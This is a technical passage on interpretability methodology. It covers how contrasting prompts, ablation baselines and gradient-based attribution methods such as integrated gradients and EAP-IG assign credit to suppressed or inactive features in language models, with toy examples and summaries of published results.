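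Closely matched pairs can also make a circuit look better than it is. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) tested published circuits by replacing all activations outside them with those from other inputs. The circuits did better when the replacements came from a matched input, such as one mentioning the same location and object, than when they could come from any input. Even with matched inputs, the circuits failed badly in some cases.

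Researchers who use a benchmark may not choose the contrasting prompt themselves. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the MIB benchmark assigns fixed contrasting inputs to each test input so that all methods get the same evaluation. This makes scores comparable, but no method would get credit for correctly identifying a suppressed feature if the assigned inputs never turned that feature on.

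### How a contrasting prompt can credit the wrong feature

Contrasting Michael Jordan with Roger Federer hides the "can't answer" feature and may also credit a tennis feature, much as the Louvre prompt could credit a Louvre feature. That credit helps explain why the model said "basketball" rather than "tennis", but not why it answered rather than saying it didn't know.

An invented name can cause a similar problem. "Michael Batkin" may turn on a "can't answer" feature, but it may also turn on features for rare surnames or for the nationality the name suggests. Any of these that affects the measured output will get credit too. A famous person with an unusual surname, such as the basketball player Giannis Antetokounmpo, can serve as a control. If a feature is active for both names, it probably responds to rare surnames. Features that are active only for Batkin are better candidates for the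 one that makes the model decline to answer.

### A procedure for choosing contrasts

An experimenter who suspects that an inactive feature matters can work through these steps:

1. Write down what the model might have done instead. "It would have said that it didn't know" and "it would have named another sport" are different alternatives, and they need different contrasting prompts.
2. Find a prompt that produces the alternative, staying as close to the clean prompt as that allows. Run the model to check that its behaviour really changes. If one change isn't enough, there may be a second suppressor, so try changing two things together.
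3. List the features that are active on either prompt, with both activations. Features with the same activation on both will get no credit. Those that are off on the clean prompt and active on the contrasting one are the inactive features that this pair can test. A feature that is off on both won't be on the list, and the experiment says nothing about its importance.
4. Patch the listed features and report the contrast along with the credit. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) follows a similar rule for whole circuits, evaluating each one together with a stated method for obtaining the replacement values.
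5. Repeat with several contrasts. Some should produce the same alternative in different ways, for example with other invented names. At least one should be a control that changes the wording but not the behaviour.

The list in the third step is short compared with the number of features in the model. If about a hundred features are active per token, as in Claude 3.5 Haiku, two prompts should give at most about two hundred candidates per token.

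*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) studies how language models answer multiple-choice questions, using two kinds of contrasting prompt. One changes the symbol of the correct option and the other changes its content. With only one of these contrasts, a component that tracks the letter "B" could look the same as one that tracks the answer "Paris".

Different contrasts often produce different lists of important components, which doesn't prove that the model uses a different mechanism each time. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found that circuits extracted from different inputs can differ in structure and still perform the same computation. For a suppressed feature, it is more useful to compare contrasts that turn it on. If the feature gets credit with five invented names and none with the control, the result is unlikely to depend on the details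 of one name.

Some behaviours have no suitable contrasting prompt. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) points out that contrasting prompts work well when they differ from the clean prompt at only a few tokens, and that researchers have mostly used them on artificial tasks designed to allow this. For example, if two prompts contain the same two sentences in opposite orders, patching puts a different word at many positions. The patched run can then go wrong because the text no longer lines up, even if most of those words have nothing to do with the behaviour.

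## Using zero, an average or a sampled value when there is no contrasting prompt

An experimenter who has no suitable contrasting prompt can replace an activation with zero, its average, its value on a random input, or a constant chosen to change the output as little as possible. If a feature is off on the clean prompt, zero leaves it off, so it gets no credit. The average turns it on very slightly. A value from a random input usually leaves it off but occasionally turns it on at full strength. The chosen constant gives the feature no credit if it is off throughout the task.

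### Definitions

In the formulas below, x is the clean prompt and f(x) is a component's activation on it. D is the reference distribution, X and X′ are independent random prompts from D, and E is an average over X and X′. The function π turns a prompt into a contrasting one, for example by replacing its names with random names. M(x) is the model's output, and M(x; b) is the output when the experimenter overwrites f with the baseline b. The loss L measures how far a patched output is from the clean one.

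| Method | Baseline | What happens to a feature that is off on x |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | It stays off |
| Mean ablation | E[f(X′)] | It turns on slightly, unless it is off throughout D |
| Resample ablation | f(X′) for one random X′ | It turns on only if X′ activates it |
| Counterfactual ablation | f(π(x)) | It turns on only if the prompt's own contrast activates it |
| Counterfactual-mean ablation | E[f(π(X′))] | It turns on in proportion to how often the contrasting prompts activate it |
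| Optimal ablation | The constant a that minimises E[L(M(X; a), M(X))] | It can stay off at no cost if it is off throughout D |

Counterfactual ablation is the patch from a contrasting prompt described in the previous section. Counterfactual-mean ablation also uses contrasting prompts, but only to calculate an average, so the clean prompt doesn't need its own closely matched contrasting prompt.

### Why zero is arbitrary for an attention head

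An attention head adds a vector to the residual stream, and there is no inherent reason to treat zero as that vector's neutral value. Suppose we add a constant c to the head's output on every input and subtract c from the fixed bias of the same layer. The model behaves the same, but zeroing the head now also removes c, so the head's credit can change. Mean ablation avoids this problem because the head's mean output also includes c.

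McGrath and colleagues note that zero is usually outside a network's normal range of activations, unless the network was trained with a technique such as layer dropout, which randomly disables layers during training. Li and Janson, who introduced optimal ablation in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, similarly note that a network trained with dropout learns to treat zero as a sign that a component is missing. However, they point out that retraining a model with dropout produces a different model, and one that is harder to interpret because dropout encourages it to spread the same computation over many components.

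Mueller noted that zero is the default value of a sparse feature. Shifting the feature by a constant would make it active almost everywhere. Zero is a natural baseline, but with it no inactive feature can receive credit, because setting an inactive feature to zero leaves the output unchanged.

### Do zeros find better circuits?

An early comparison gave some support to using zeros, although its results were mixed. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that finds a circuit by removing unimportant connections. ACDC starts at the output and works backwards. At each component, it replaces the value from one incoming connection at a time with a baseline, and removes that connection permanently if the loss rises by less than a chosen threshold.

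Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC with contrasting activations and with zeros, then compared the circuits it found with known ones. Two tasks used tiny models compiled from short programs, and the other three used circuits that researchers had mapped by hand in language models. A score of 1 in the table means ACDC perfectly separated the connections in the known circuit from the rest.

| Task | Contrasting activations | Zeros |
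|---|---|---|
| Proportion of x's so far (compiled) | 0.679 | 1.000 |
| Reversing a list (compiled) | 0.200 | 1.000 |
| Completing Python documentation | 0.982 | 0.906 |
| Completing a date range with a later year | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| Indirect object identification | 0.869 | 0.539 |

Zeros worked much better than contrasting activations on the compiled models, but worse on all three language tasks. In one run on Python documentation, ACDC found a circuit of 177 connections with zeros and one of 98 with contrasting activations. The larger circuit also matched the full model's predictions less closely.

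In a fourth language task, the model continues a repeated sequence, such as completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley". On this task, ACDC and two other algorithms all found circuits with generally lower loss when they used zeros. Conmy and colleagues weren't sure why, but suggested that models contain "negative" components, which work against the task, and that zeros disrupt these more. However, zeros also gave lower losses when the researchers scrambled the model's weights, so a low loss is weak evidence that the algorithm found the real mechanism.

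Miller and colleagues later explained the results on the compiled models. Conmy and colleagues had defined the correct circuit as the connections needed under zero ablation, but had searched for it by replacing activations with those from other inputs. The two kinds of ablation can require different circuits, as the x-counting example in the previous section showed. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation to define the circuit and to search for it, all three algorithms recovered it perfectly.

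Zero ablation did better on the compiled models because it matched how their reference circuits were defined. A mismatch may partly explain why it did worse on the language tasks, since researchers had mapped those circuits using averages or contrasting activations. None of these comparisons used sparse features, so they give no reason to expect zero ablation to find an inactive feature.

### Why an average gives rare features almost no credit

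Let p be the share of tokens in D on which a sparse feature is active, which is its firing rate. Let s be its average activation on those tokens, which is its typical strength. On the remaining tokens its activation is zero, so its overall average is

E[f(X′)] = p × s + (1 − p) × 0 = ps.

Suppose a feature is off on the clean prompt but active on a fraction p of all prompts, with average strength s when active. Suppose also that each unit of activation would lower the measured output by w. Turning the feature on at strength s would give it a credit of ws. Mean ablation sets it to its average over all prompts, ps, so it gets a credit of only wps.

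This factor can be tiny. If about a hundred features out of 30 million are active on each token, the average feature is active on one token in 300,000. Suppose such a feature would lower the logit difference by 6 points at its typical strength, enough to reverse many answers. Mean ablation gives it a credit of 0.00002. A feature that is active on a tenth of all tokens but lowers the logit difference by only 0.01 points gets 0.001, fifty times as much. Ranking inactive features by this credit therefore favours common features over those with large effects.

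These figures apply when the output changes in proportion to the feature's activation. If the output changes only when the activation crosses a threshold, as in the earlier example of counting refusals, the credit can be exactly zero.

The choice of D matters as much as the choice to use an average. A reader commented on a post by Miller and colleagues that "mean ablation" is underspecified without a named set of inputs, and they agreed. Their example was the mechanism that makes a model output a name. An average over indirect object prompts preserves its effect because every prompt calls for a name, whereas an average over ordinary web text should remove it.

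For an inactive feature, the same change can help or hurt. Some web text will activate the feature, but such inputs may be so rare that its average is close to zero. Counterfactual-mean ablation, which averages over contrasting prompts instead, is more promising. If these prompts all ask about unknown people and all activate a "can't answer" feature, then p is 1 and the feature gets the full credit of ws. Its average can therefore be thousands of times higher than over web text.

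An average can also come from fewer prompts than the experimenter intended. Li and Janson averaged activations separately for each token position, but noticed that only the longest prompts reach the last positions. The average at the final position could be the activation from a single prompt, so they pooled all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt. Without pooling, a rare feature's baseline at a late position could be zero or full strength, depending on whether the feature was active in that one prompt.

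### Averaging activations and averaging effects

Resample ablation measures the effect of each random replacement and then averages these effects. Mean ablation averages the activations and measures the effect of the result. McGrath and colleagues stress that these procedures are quite different. In the notation above, they produce

- mean ablation: M(x; E[f(X′)])
- resample ablation: E[M(x; f(X′))]

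If a feature is off on the clean prompt, a share p of the sampled replacements turn it on and the rest change nothing. Its average credit from resampling is therefore p times the average credit it gets when a replacement turns it on. As in the toy model, this equals the credit from mean ablation if the output changes linearly with the activation, but not necessarily if there is a threshold.

Resampling does not solve the problem of rare features, because the average credit it gives also contains the factor p. Resampling also needs many samples. If a feature is active on one token in 10,000, an experimenter needs about 30,000 independent draws for a 95% chance of activating it at least once.

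The individual results are more useful than the average here, because every draw that activates the feature shows its effect at a realistic strength. An experimenter can report the credit for those draws separately, along with how often they occur. Searching a large set of texts for inputs that activate the feature and drawing only from those would be quicker, but the experimenter then needs to know which feature to look for.

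McGrath and colleagues think resampling is probably the most principled of the ablation methods they list, because every replacement value has occurred on a real input. They also like that the experimenter can choose inputs that share any property that might otherwise confound the result. But once the experimenter inserts a value into another run, it sits among activations that may never accompany it in normal use.

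A sampled value can also push the output towards a specific wrong answer. Miller and colleagues describe a model that has to name an athlete's sport from three options. With averaged activations, the model could only guess, and got 33% right. Resampled activations steered it towards a particular wrong sport, so it got none right.

### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson argue that most ablation methods do two kinds of damage at once. *Deletion* removes information about the prompt that the model would have used, while *spoofing* inserts false information. The false information may make the model treat the prompt as a different one, or it may conflict with information from other components and produce activations unlike any from training.

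Li and Janson illustrate the difference between removing a component's information and replacing it with wrong information. Their example is a model that has two possible inputs and two possible labels, and relies on a single component to tell the inputs apart. Without that component's information, the model should ideally give each label a probability of 50%. They measure loss with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they diverge. The 50% predictions give a loss of about 0.69. If the experimenter instead inserts the component's value from the other input, the model gives the wrong label a probability of 100% and the loss is infinite.

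Li and Janson want importance to reflect deletion alone. They ask how well the model could have performed a task without the component, and derive four requirements from this question:

- The measure is the average loss of the patched output relative to the model's own clean output, over the prompts in the task. They call the increase caused by an ablation the *ablation loss gap*.
- The experimenter changes only the component in question.
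- The replacement value contains no information about the current prompt. Li and Janson call this *total ablation*. Zero, mean and resample ablation all qualify.
- Subject to these conditions, the patched model performs as well as possible.

The argument depends mostly on the last requirement. If two replacements both contain no information about the prompt but one does more damage, lost information can't explain the difference, because both lose all of it. The extra damage must come from spoofing, meaning something the worse replacement inserted. The replacement that does the least damage is therefore the best measure of deletion, and optimal ablation finds it.

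The proof that no total ablation method has a smaller gap takes four steps:

1. Let g(a) be the average loss over the task when the experimenter inserts the same value a on every prompt.
2. A total ablation method inserts some value A, which may be random but does not depend on the prompt. The method's gap is therefore the average of g(A) over the possible values of A.
3. By definition, the optimal constant a* minimises g, so g(a*) is no larger than g(a) for any other value a.
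4. An average can't be smaller than the smallest value in it, so the method's gap is at least g(a*), which is the gap for optimal ablation.

Step 2 fails for counterfactual ablation because the replacement comes from a modified version of the current prompt. The replacement may preserve useful information about the prompt, so counterfactual ablation's gap could be smaller than the optimal gap.

There is generally no formula for a*, so Li and Janson start from the component's average on the task and adjust it by gradient descent to reduce the loss. The average is already optimal if the output is a linear function of the component and the loss is the squared difference between the outputs. In this sense, optimal ablation extends mean ablation to networks with thresholds and other nonlinearities.

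Optimal ablation doesn't always eliminate spoofing. If every value a component can take gives later layers definite information about the input, even the best constant will insert some false information.

The best constant may also activate mechanisms that the model doesn't normally use for the task. Li and Janson acknowledge this risk but doubt that a model would have many such "dormant" mechanisms for a complex task, because the redundancy would be wasteful. The Hydra effect is some evidence against their view. McGrath and colleagues found that later layers compensate for a kind of damage that never happens in normal use, and remarked that this appears to waste parameters. If the constant for an attention head turned on features that were off on every prompt in the task, the gap might be small only because of those features, even though they have no role in an unpatched run.

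### Results on indirect object identification

Li and Janson tested the methods on GPT-2 small, using the task of completing a sentence with the right name. They ablated its 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers one at a time. For counterfactual ablation, they replaced the names in each prompt with random ones. The table gives the correlation between each method's ranking of the components and the ranking from counterfactual ablation.

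| Method | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | Optimal gap as a share of this method's gap (median component) | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% | 0.0584 |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% | 0.0405 |
| Resample | 0.828 | 17.7% | 0.0559 |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.833 | 31.7% | 0.0412 |
| Optimal | 0.907 | 100% | 0.0035 |
| Counterfactual | 1 | 88.9% | 0.0296 |

For the median component, the optimal gap was about a ninth of the gap from zeroing. Li and Janson attribute the rest of the damage from zeroing to spoofing. Resampling did little better than zeroing by this standard, even though its values come from real inputs.

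The rank correlations are harder to interpret because counterfactual ablation, the method Li and Janson used for comparison, isn't known to give the right answer. They chose it because they consider it perhaps the best earlier measure of deletion. The two methods also disagree more than the correlation of 0.907 suggests. Their gaps were similar for the median component, but the average gap was more than eight times as large for counterfactual ablation, so the methods must differ greatly on some components.

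The experiment also had no sparse features. Optimal and counterfactual ablation can give completely different results for a feature that is inactive on every task prompt but active on the contrasting prompts.

### Optimal ablation of a feature that is off throughout the task

If a model's "can't answer" feature is off on every question in a set about famous people, setting it to zero changes none of the outputs, so the loss is zero. No constant can do better, so the optimal gap is also zero. Mean and resample ablation over the same questions also insert zero, so they too assign the feature no importance.

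A baseline from questions about unknown people would turn the feature on and might make the model refuse. The feature would then have a large gap, but by Li and Janson's argument all of the damage is due to spoofing, because the optimal gap is zero. This fits their definitions, since a feature with the same value on every question carries no information about which question the model is answering, so there is none to delete.

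The argument also applies to active features. Any component with the same activation throughout the task has an optimal gap of zero, because the experimenter can choose that activation as the constant. If the task consists of a single prompt, every component meets this condition. Optimal ablation therefore can't explain the output on a single prompt. It needs a range of prompts on which the component's activation varies.

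Including some questions about unknown people would give the "can't answer" feature a positive gap, but most of that gap might come from the questions where the feature is active. For example, suppose a feature is on for 10% of prompts and lowers the output by 1 point when on, and the loss is the squared change in the output.

| Method | Loss where the feature was off | Loss where the feature was on | Average over all prompts |
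|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Mean, which is also optimal here | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Resample | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.18 |

Nine tenths of the optimal gap of 0.09 comes from the prompts where the feature was on. An experimenter who sees only the average gap could conclude that the feature matters for the task, but would learn almost nothing about whether it mattered that the feature was off on the other 90% of prompts. With resampling, half of the gap comes from the prompts where it was off, but the gap is also twice the optimal one, and Li and Janson would call the excess spoofing.

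### Why an experimenter might insert false information on purpose

The only way to find out what an inactive feature would have done if it had fired is to make it fire. Any activation above zero then misrepresents the clean prompt, which is the purpose of the experiment. Similarly, removing a smoke alarm from a house with no fire changes nothing, but holding a smoking match under it shows what it would do in a fire, even though the smoke falsely indicates one.

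Optimal ablation and deliberate insertion are therefore suited to different questions. Optimal ablation measures how much the model relies on a component's information to perform a task. Someone looking for the parts of a model that are enough to answer questions about famous people can leave out the "can't answer" feature if it is always off. Insertion measures what the feature would do if it came on. This measurement is needed to explain why the model answered a question instead of declining, because the model may have answered partly because the feature was off.

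Li and Janson's warning about contradictory information still applies to an insertion. If the experimenter turns on the "can't answer" feature in a question about Michael Jordan, the features that respond to his name remain active. Later layers then receive a combination that may never occur naturally, and a strange output might be due more to the contradiction than to the feature's usual effect.

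The strength of the insertion also matters, because a large enough activation might make a normally harmless feature change the answer. The overall average is too weak, since it is far below the feature's typical strength when active. A better choice is s, the average over only the inputs where the feature is active, or a set of individual activations from those inputs. The experimenter should report the strength used alongside the credit, as well as how often the feature is active in the reference distribution.

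The same "can't answer" feature could then have an optimal gap of zero over questions about famous people and receive large credit when the experimenter inserts it. These results don't conflict, because the model needs no information from the feature to answer the questions but might not answer them if the feature were active.

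## Gradient methods and the baseline of integrated gradients

Patching components one at a time requires a separate run of the model for each, which is too slow for large models. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations when Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, processes a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Gradient methods estimate the credit of every component from a few runs. They still need a baseline, and a feature whose activation equals its baseline gets no credit. They can also miss a component whose activation differs from the baseline if the gradient is zero, and they are especially likely to miss suppressors this way.

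### Attribution patching

The gradient of the output with respect to an activation is the rate at which the output changes when the activation changes slightly. *Attribution patching*, which Neel Nanda proposed as a fast substitute for activation patching, multiplies this rate by the change that a patch would make. If a is the clean activation, b is the baseline and M is the measured output, then

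credit ≈ (a − b) × ∂M/∂a,

with the gradient taken in the clean run. This is a first-order estimate, meaning that it treats the output as a straight-line function of the activation. One run on the clean prompt, one on the contrasting prompt and one backward pass, which computes the gradients, give an estimate for every component at once.

Kramár and colleagues use these estimates to shortlist components for actual patching. They patch components in order from the largest estimate down, which reveals any estimates that were too large. A component whose estimate is wrongly close to zero ranks near the bottom, so they probably never patch it.

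Gradient estimates also follow the equal-activation rule, because they multiply the gradient by (a − b). In the toy model, where the answer score is A = 3 − 4R, the gradient with respect to the "can't answer" feature R is −4 even when R is off. With a baseline of zero, R's estimated credit is (0 − 0) × (−4) = 0. With a baseline of 1, taken from a prompt about an unknown name, it is (0 − 1) × (−4) = 4, which matches the result of a real patch.

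The estimate is linear, so it also gives the same average credit for mean ablation as for resampling, even in the example of counting refusals, where the two differ.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced *integrated gradients* in 2017 to explain a network's output in terms of its inputs. Instead of taking the gradient at one point, the method averages it along a path from a baseline x′ to the actual input x. For input number i and output F, the credit is

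IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα.

Here α moves from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. The credits add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called *completeness*. This holds because, by the chain rule, the rate at which F changes along the path is the sum over all inputs of (x_i − x′_i) × ∂F/∂x_i. Integrating this rate from α = 0 to α = 1 gives the total change in F, and each input's share of that total is its integrated gradient.

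The same formula works for activations inside a network. If only one activation changes along the path, completeness means it gets credit for the whole change in the output, so its integrated gradient equals the credit it would get from a real patch. If several activations change together, the method divides their joint effect among them.

This division matters when a feature has two suppressors, because integrated gradients can then find suppressors that single patches miss. In the earlier example of a known name (K) and a document (D), R = ReLU(1 − 2K − 2D), and patching either suppressor alone had no effect. If integrated gradients moves both from 0 to 1 together, R is on for the first quarter of the path, where the gradient of A with respect to each suppressor is 8. Each gets a credit of 8 × ¼ = 2, and the two credits add up to the 4-point difference in the answer score.

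Integrated gradients still gives no credit to a feature at its baseline, because the factor (x_i − x′_i) is zero. The standard example comes from images, where the usual baseline is all black. If a classifier recognises a black bear in the snow, the bear's perfectly black pixels get no credit, even though the classifier may have recognised the bear by its colour. With a white baseline, white pixels would get no credit instead.

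Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, report an argument by Ancona and colleagues that explains the difficulty. A baseline value is supposed to represent a missing feature, but it must also be a value the input could take, so the same number can represent a missing feature or an ordinary observation. A sparse feature has this problem at zero, which is both the value an experimenter uses to remove the feature and the value the model computes when the feature is off.

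### When the gradient is zero

Attribution patching also fails on the toy model's suppressor, K, whose true credit is 4. Since R = ReLU(1 − 2K), a known name (K = 1) puts R's input at −1, well below its threshold. A small change in K leaves R at zero, so the gradient of A with respect to K is 0, and K's estimated credit is 0 too. At K = 0, where R is on, the gradient is 8, which would give an estimate of 8. On the path from K = 0 to K = 1, the gradient is 8 for the first half and 0 for the second, so integrated gradients gives the correct credit of 4.

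The table compares the methods on both components. For the integrated-gradients rows, K and R each move separately.

| Method and baseline | K's credit | R's credit |
|---|---|---|
| Real patch, zero | 4 | 0 |
| Attribution patching, zero | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, zero | 4 | 0 |
| Real patch, unknown name | 4 | 4 |
| Attribution patching, unknown name | 0 | 4 |
| Integrated gradients, unknown name | 4 | 4 |

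Attribution patching from a zero baseline misses the whole mechanism because it gives no credit to either R or K. R has a usable gradient, but its activation equals the baseline. K's activation differs from the baseline, but its gradient is zero. Correcting both therefore requires a better baseline for R and a better gradient for K.

### Two repairs in AtP\*

Kramár and colleagues found the same kind of error in the attention heads of real language models. A head scores each token it could attend to by comparing a query vector with the token's key vector, then converts the scores into shares of attention. When one token already has nearly all the attention, small changes to the scores hardly alter the shares, so the gradient is close to zero even if the contrasting prompt would completely redirect the head's attention.

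The improved method, AtP\*, recomputes the attention weights exactly with the patched query or key, and uses gradients only for the computation after that. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes. On the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, it greatly reduced the number of important components that received low estimates.

This repair applies to attention, so it would not help with K, whose effect disappears at a feature's threshold, but the same idea should work there. Recomputing R with K set to 0 gives R = 1, and multiplying the change in R by the gradient, −4, gives K the correct credit of 4. The experimenter would have to recompute the features that K might be suppressing, including those that are off on the clean prompt.

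The other repair deals with cancellation between direct and indirect effects. Suppose a component raises the output by 10 points directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, for a total effect of 1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect part by 10%, the estimated total is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true value. The Hydra effect, in which later layers compensate for a patch, could easily produce such near-cancellations. AtP\* reduces the problem by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates, which takes L backward passes in a model with L layers.

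Kramár and colleagues report that plain attribution patching found important components with less compute than any alternative they tested, and that AtP\* improved on it. Most of the improvement on attention components came from recomputing attention. To check for missed components, they also patch random groups of low-ranked components, which puts a statistical limit on the remaining effects. Neither the changes in AtP\* nor this check can reveal a feature that is off on both prompts.

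### EAP-IG

*Edge attribution patching* (EAP) applies the first-order estimate to the connections between components. It multiplies the change in the source component's output by the gradient at the target component's input. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) introduced EAP-IG, which replaces the single gradient with the average gradient over blends of the clean and contrasting prompts. It blends the prompts' token embeddings because the text itself can't be blended.

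Blending also lets the experimenter measure credit by KL divergence from the clean predictions. The divergence is at its minimum at the clean prompt, so its gradient there is zero and plain EAP assigns zero credit to every component. The gradient is generally non-zero at the blended points.

Hanna and colleagues compared EAP, EAP-IG and real patching on six tasks in GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 connections. They measured faithfulness by replacing the value of every connection outside the circuit with its contrasting value. A score of 1 means the circuit matched the full model's performance, and 0 means it did no better than the model on the contrasting prompts.

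- On subject-verb agreement, such as completing "The keys on the cabinet" with "are", EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they reached 1,000 connections. EAP had missed an essential connection from the token representations to the first MLP layer.
- On naming a country from its capital, EAP-IG's circuits scored at least 0.2 higher than EAP's at every size.
- On choosing a year later than a given one, EAP-IG's advantage was about 0.1 for small circuits.
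- On indirect object identification, both gradient methods levelled off at about 0.6 when they used the logit difference, while real patching quickly passed 0.8.

Replications in GPT-2 XL and a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model also favoured EAP-IG wherever the methods clearly differed.

EAP-IG found more faithful circuits than EAP, but its estimates of credit were not consistently more accurate. Its ranking of all the connections agreed less well with real patching, though it was better at identifying the most important ones. A high faithfulness score also doesn't guarantee that a circuit is complete. On one task, where the model names the category a thing belongs to, EAP-IG with KL divergence found more faithful circuits than real patching did. Hanna and colleagues warn that it may have done so by leaving out components that work against the task.

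They used five blends per prompt pair, so EAP-IG takes about five times as long as EAP. Circuits found with two blends were unfaithful on the year task, while three or more blends gave similar results on the three tasks they checked. Averaging the gradients from the clean and contrasting prompts did about as well as EAP-IG on every task except subject-verb agreement.

### How strong suppression can defeat a few steps

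Such a small number of steps may not be enough for a strong suppressor. Stronger suppression turns the feature off sooner along the path from the contrasting prompt, so the suppressor has a gradient over a shorter stretch of the path. The table shows K's estimated credit in the toy model and in a version where K suppresses R more strongly. The true credit is 4 in both. K moves from 0 to 1 in equal steps, and the gradient exactly at the threshold is set to zero, as in common software.

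| Where the method takes gradients | R = ReLU(1 − 2K) | R = ReLU(1 − 5K) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt only | 0 | 0 |
| K = 0.5 and 1 | 0 | 0 |
| K = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 | 3.2 | 0 |
| K = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 | 4 | 4 |
| Clean and contrasting prompts, averaged | 4 | 10 |

The second and third rows follow EAP-IG's spacing, which includes the clean prompt but not the contrasting one. With strong suppression, five steps miss K entirely. In a real network, blending the token representations would not move K so evenly, so the failure could be milder or worse.

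Implementations of EAP-IG space their steps differently. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) notes that in the MIB benchmark's code, EAP-IG with one step takes its gradient at the contrasting prompt. In Hanna and colleagues' version, one step takes it at the clean prompt, which makes it the same as EAP. In the original toy model, the first choice gives K a credit of 8 and the second gives it 0. An experimenter looking for suppressors should include the contrasting end of the path, increase the number of steps until the credits stabilize, and confirm the leading candidates with actual patches.

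### Sparse feature circuits

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) applied these methods to sparse autoencoder features in Pythia-70M, a small language model, and built circuits from the features with the largest estimated effects. They found that attribution patching was generally accurate for features but underestimated effects in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients with ten steps was considerably better there, so they used it in their experiments.

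The baseline for paired prompts is each feature's activation on the contrasting prompt, and for single prompts it is zero. Both the attribution-patching and integrated-gradients formulas use these baselines, so whether an inactive feature receives credit can depend on which kind of prompt is used.

The data are pairs of prompts that test subject-verb agreement, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". A feature must be active on at least one of the two prompts to receive credit for the model's choice of "is" over "are". A feature for plural nouns can receive credit even though it would be off on the first prompt, because it would be active on the second.

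With single prompts, the baseline is zero, so a feature receives no credit on a prompt where it is off. In one application, Marks and colleagues train a classifier to predict a person's profession from biographies of male professors and female nurses. A feature that responds to "he" would be off in a nurse's biography. Its absence might favour "nurse", but it receives no credit there. Marks and colleagues average each feature's effects over the whole dataset, so this feature can still enter the circuit through the professors' biographies, where it is active, but a feature that is off in every biography cannot.

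That omission does no harm in this application, which aims to stop the classifier from relying on gender. Marks and colleagues found a circuit of 67 features and removed the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession. On a balanced test set, the classifier's accuracy at predicting gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance, and its accuracy at predicting profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%. Removing a feature that never fires on the data would have changed nothing, so a zero baseline suits the task. It would be less suitable for explaining a single classification, because the absence of a male pronoun may be part of the reason for the answer.

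Marks and colleagues tested the faithfulness of the agreement circuits with mean ablation, so they chose the features with one baseline and evaluated the circuits with another. Because a feature's average activation is often much lower than its activation on a contrasting prompt, an inactive feature that received high credit during selection could make little difference in the faithfulness test.

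### Why zero need not mean missing

In some medical data, a value of zero can indicate disease. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of oesophageal manometry, which records pressure in the gullet during swallowing. Some disorders show up as an absence of the normal pressure pattern, so the diseased region of the recording has low values. With a baseline of zeros, the factor (x_i − x′_i) is close to zero in the region that matters most for the diagnosis.

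Geiger and colleagues propose using a healthy version of the patient's recording as the baseline. This version must look like real medical data, stay close to the original, and give the classifier almost no evidence of the disease. Because it contains the pressure pattern that the patient lacks, the missing pattern can receive credit. Similarly, in a language model, a contrasting prompt that turns on a "can't answer" feature lets that feature receive credit for being inactive on the original prompt.

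They also define a *perfect counterfactual baseline*. It gives a neutral prediction and differs from the actual input only in S, a minimal set of coordinates responsible for the prediction. They prove that integrated gradients then puts all its credit on S:

1. Outside S, x_i equals x′_i, so the factor (x_i − x′_i) is zero and the credit is zero.
2. By completeness, all the credits add up to F(x) − F(x′). Since the credits outside S are zero, those inside S must account for the whole difference.

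The proof is correct, but the result follows mostly from the definition. Any baseline gives all the credit to the coordinates where it differs from the input, whether or not they caused the prediction. The hard part is finding a baseline that differs only in the causes of the prediction. The theorem guarantees that a suppressed feature that is off on both prompts gets zero credit, however important it is.

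Perfect counterfactuals are rarely available, so Geiger and colleagues prove a second result for approximate ones. Under smoothness assumptions, the error in the credits is at most a constant times the baseline's distance from the perfect one. This limits the worst case but doesn't guarantee that the nearer of two baselines will do better. In a synthetic test where they knew the perfect baseline, the credits did get steadily worse as the baseline moved away from it towards zeros. They also used healthy images generated by two kinds of neural network as baselines, and report more faithful credits than with standard baselines on three medical datasets.

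A baseline close to the original carries the same risk as a pair of inputs that differ too little, because the change may remove only one of two suppressors.

### Should a baseline be neutral?

Morasso and colleagues argue that a baseline should lie on the classifier's decision boundary, where the network gives the possible answers equal scores. Their algorithm searches for points on the boundary and picks the best one for each input. They tested it only on synthetic data, and their guidelines concern a network's inputs rather than its internal features.

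In the toy model, a boundary baseline would turn R on only partly. If the model refuses whenever R exceeds 0.5, the boundary is at R = 0.5, and R gets a credit of 2 instead of 4. This credit explains why the model answered rather than being undecided. A baseline from an actual refusal better explains why it answered rather than refused. A boundary point may also not match any realistic prompt, since a name that the model half recognises may be hard to find.

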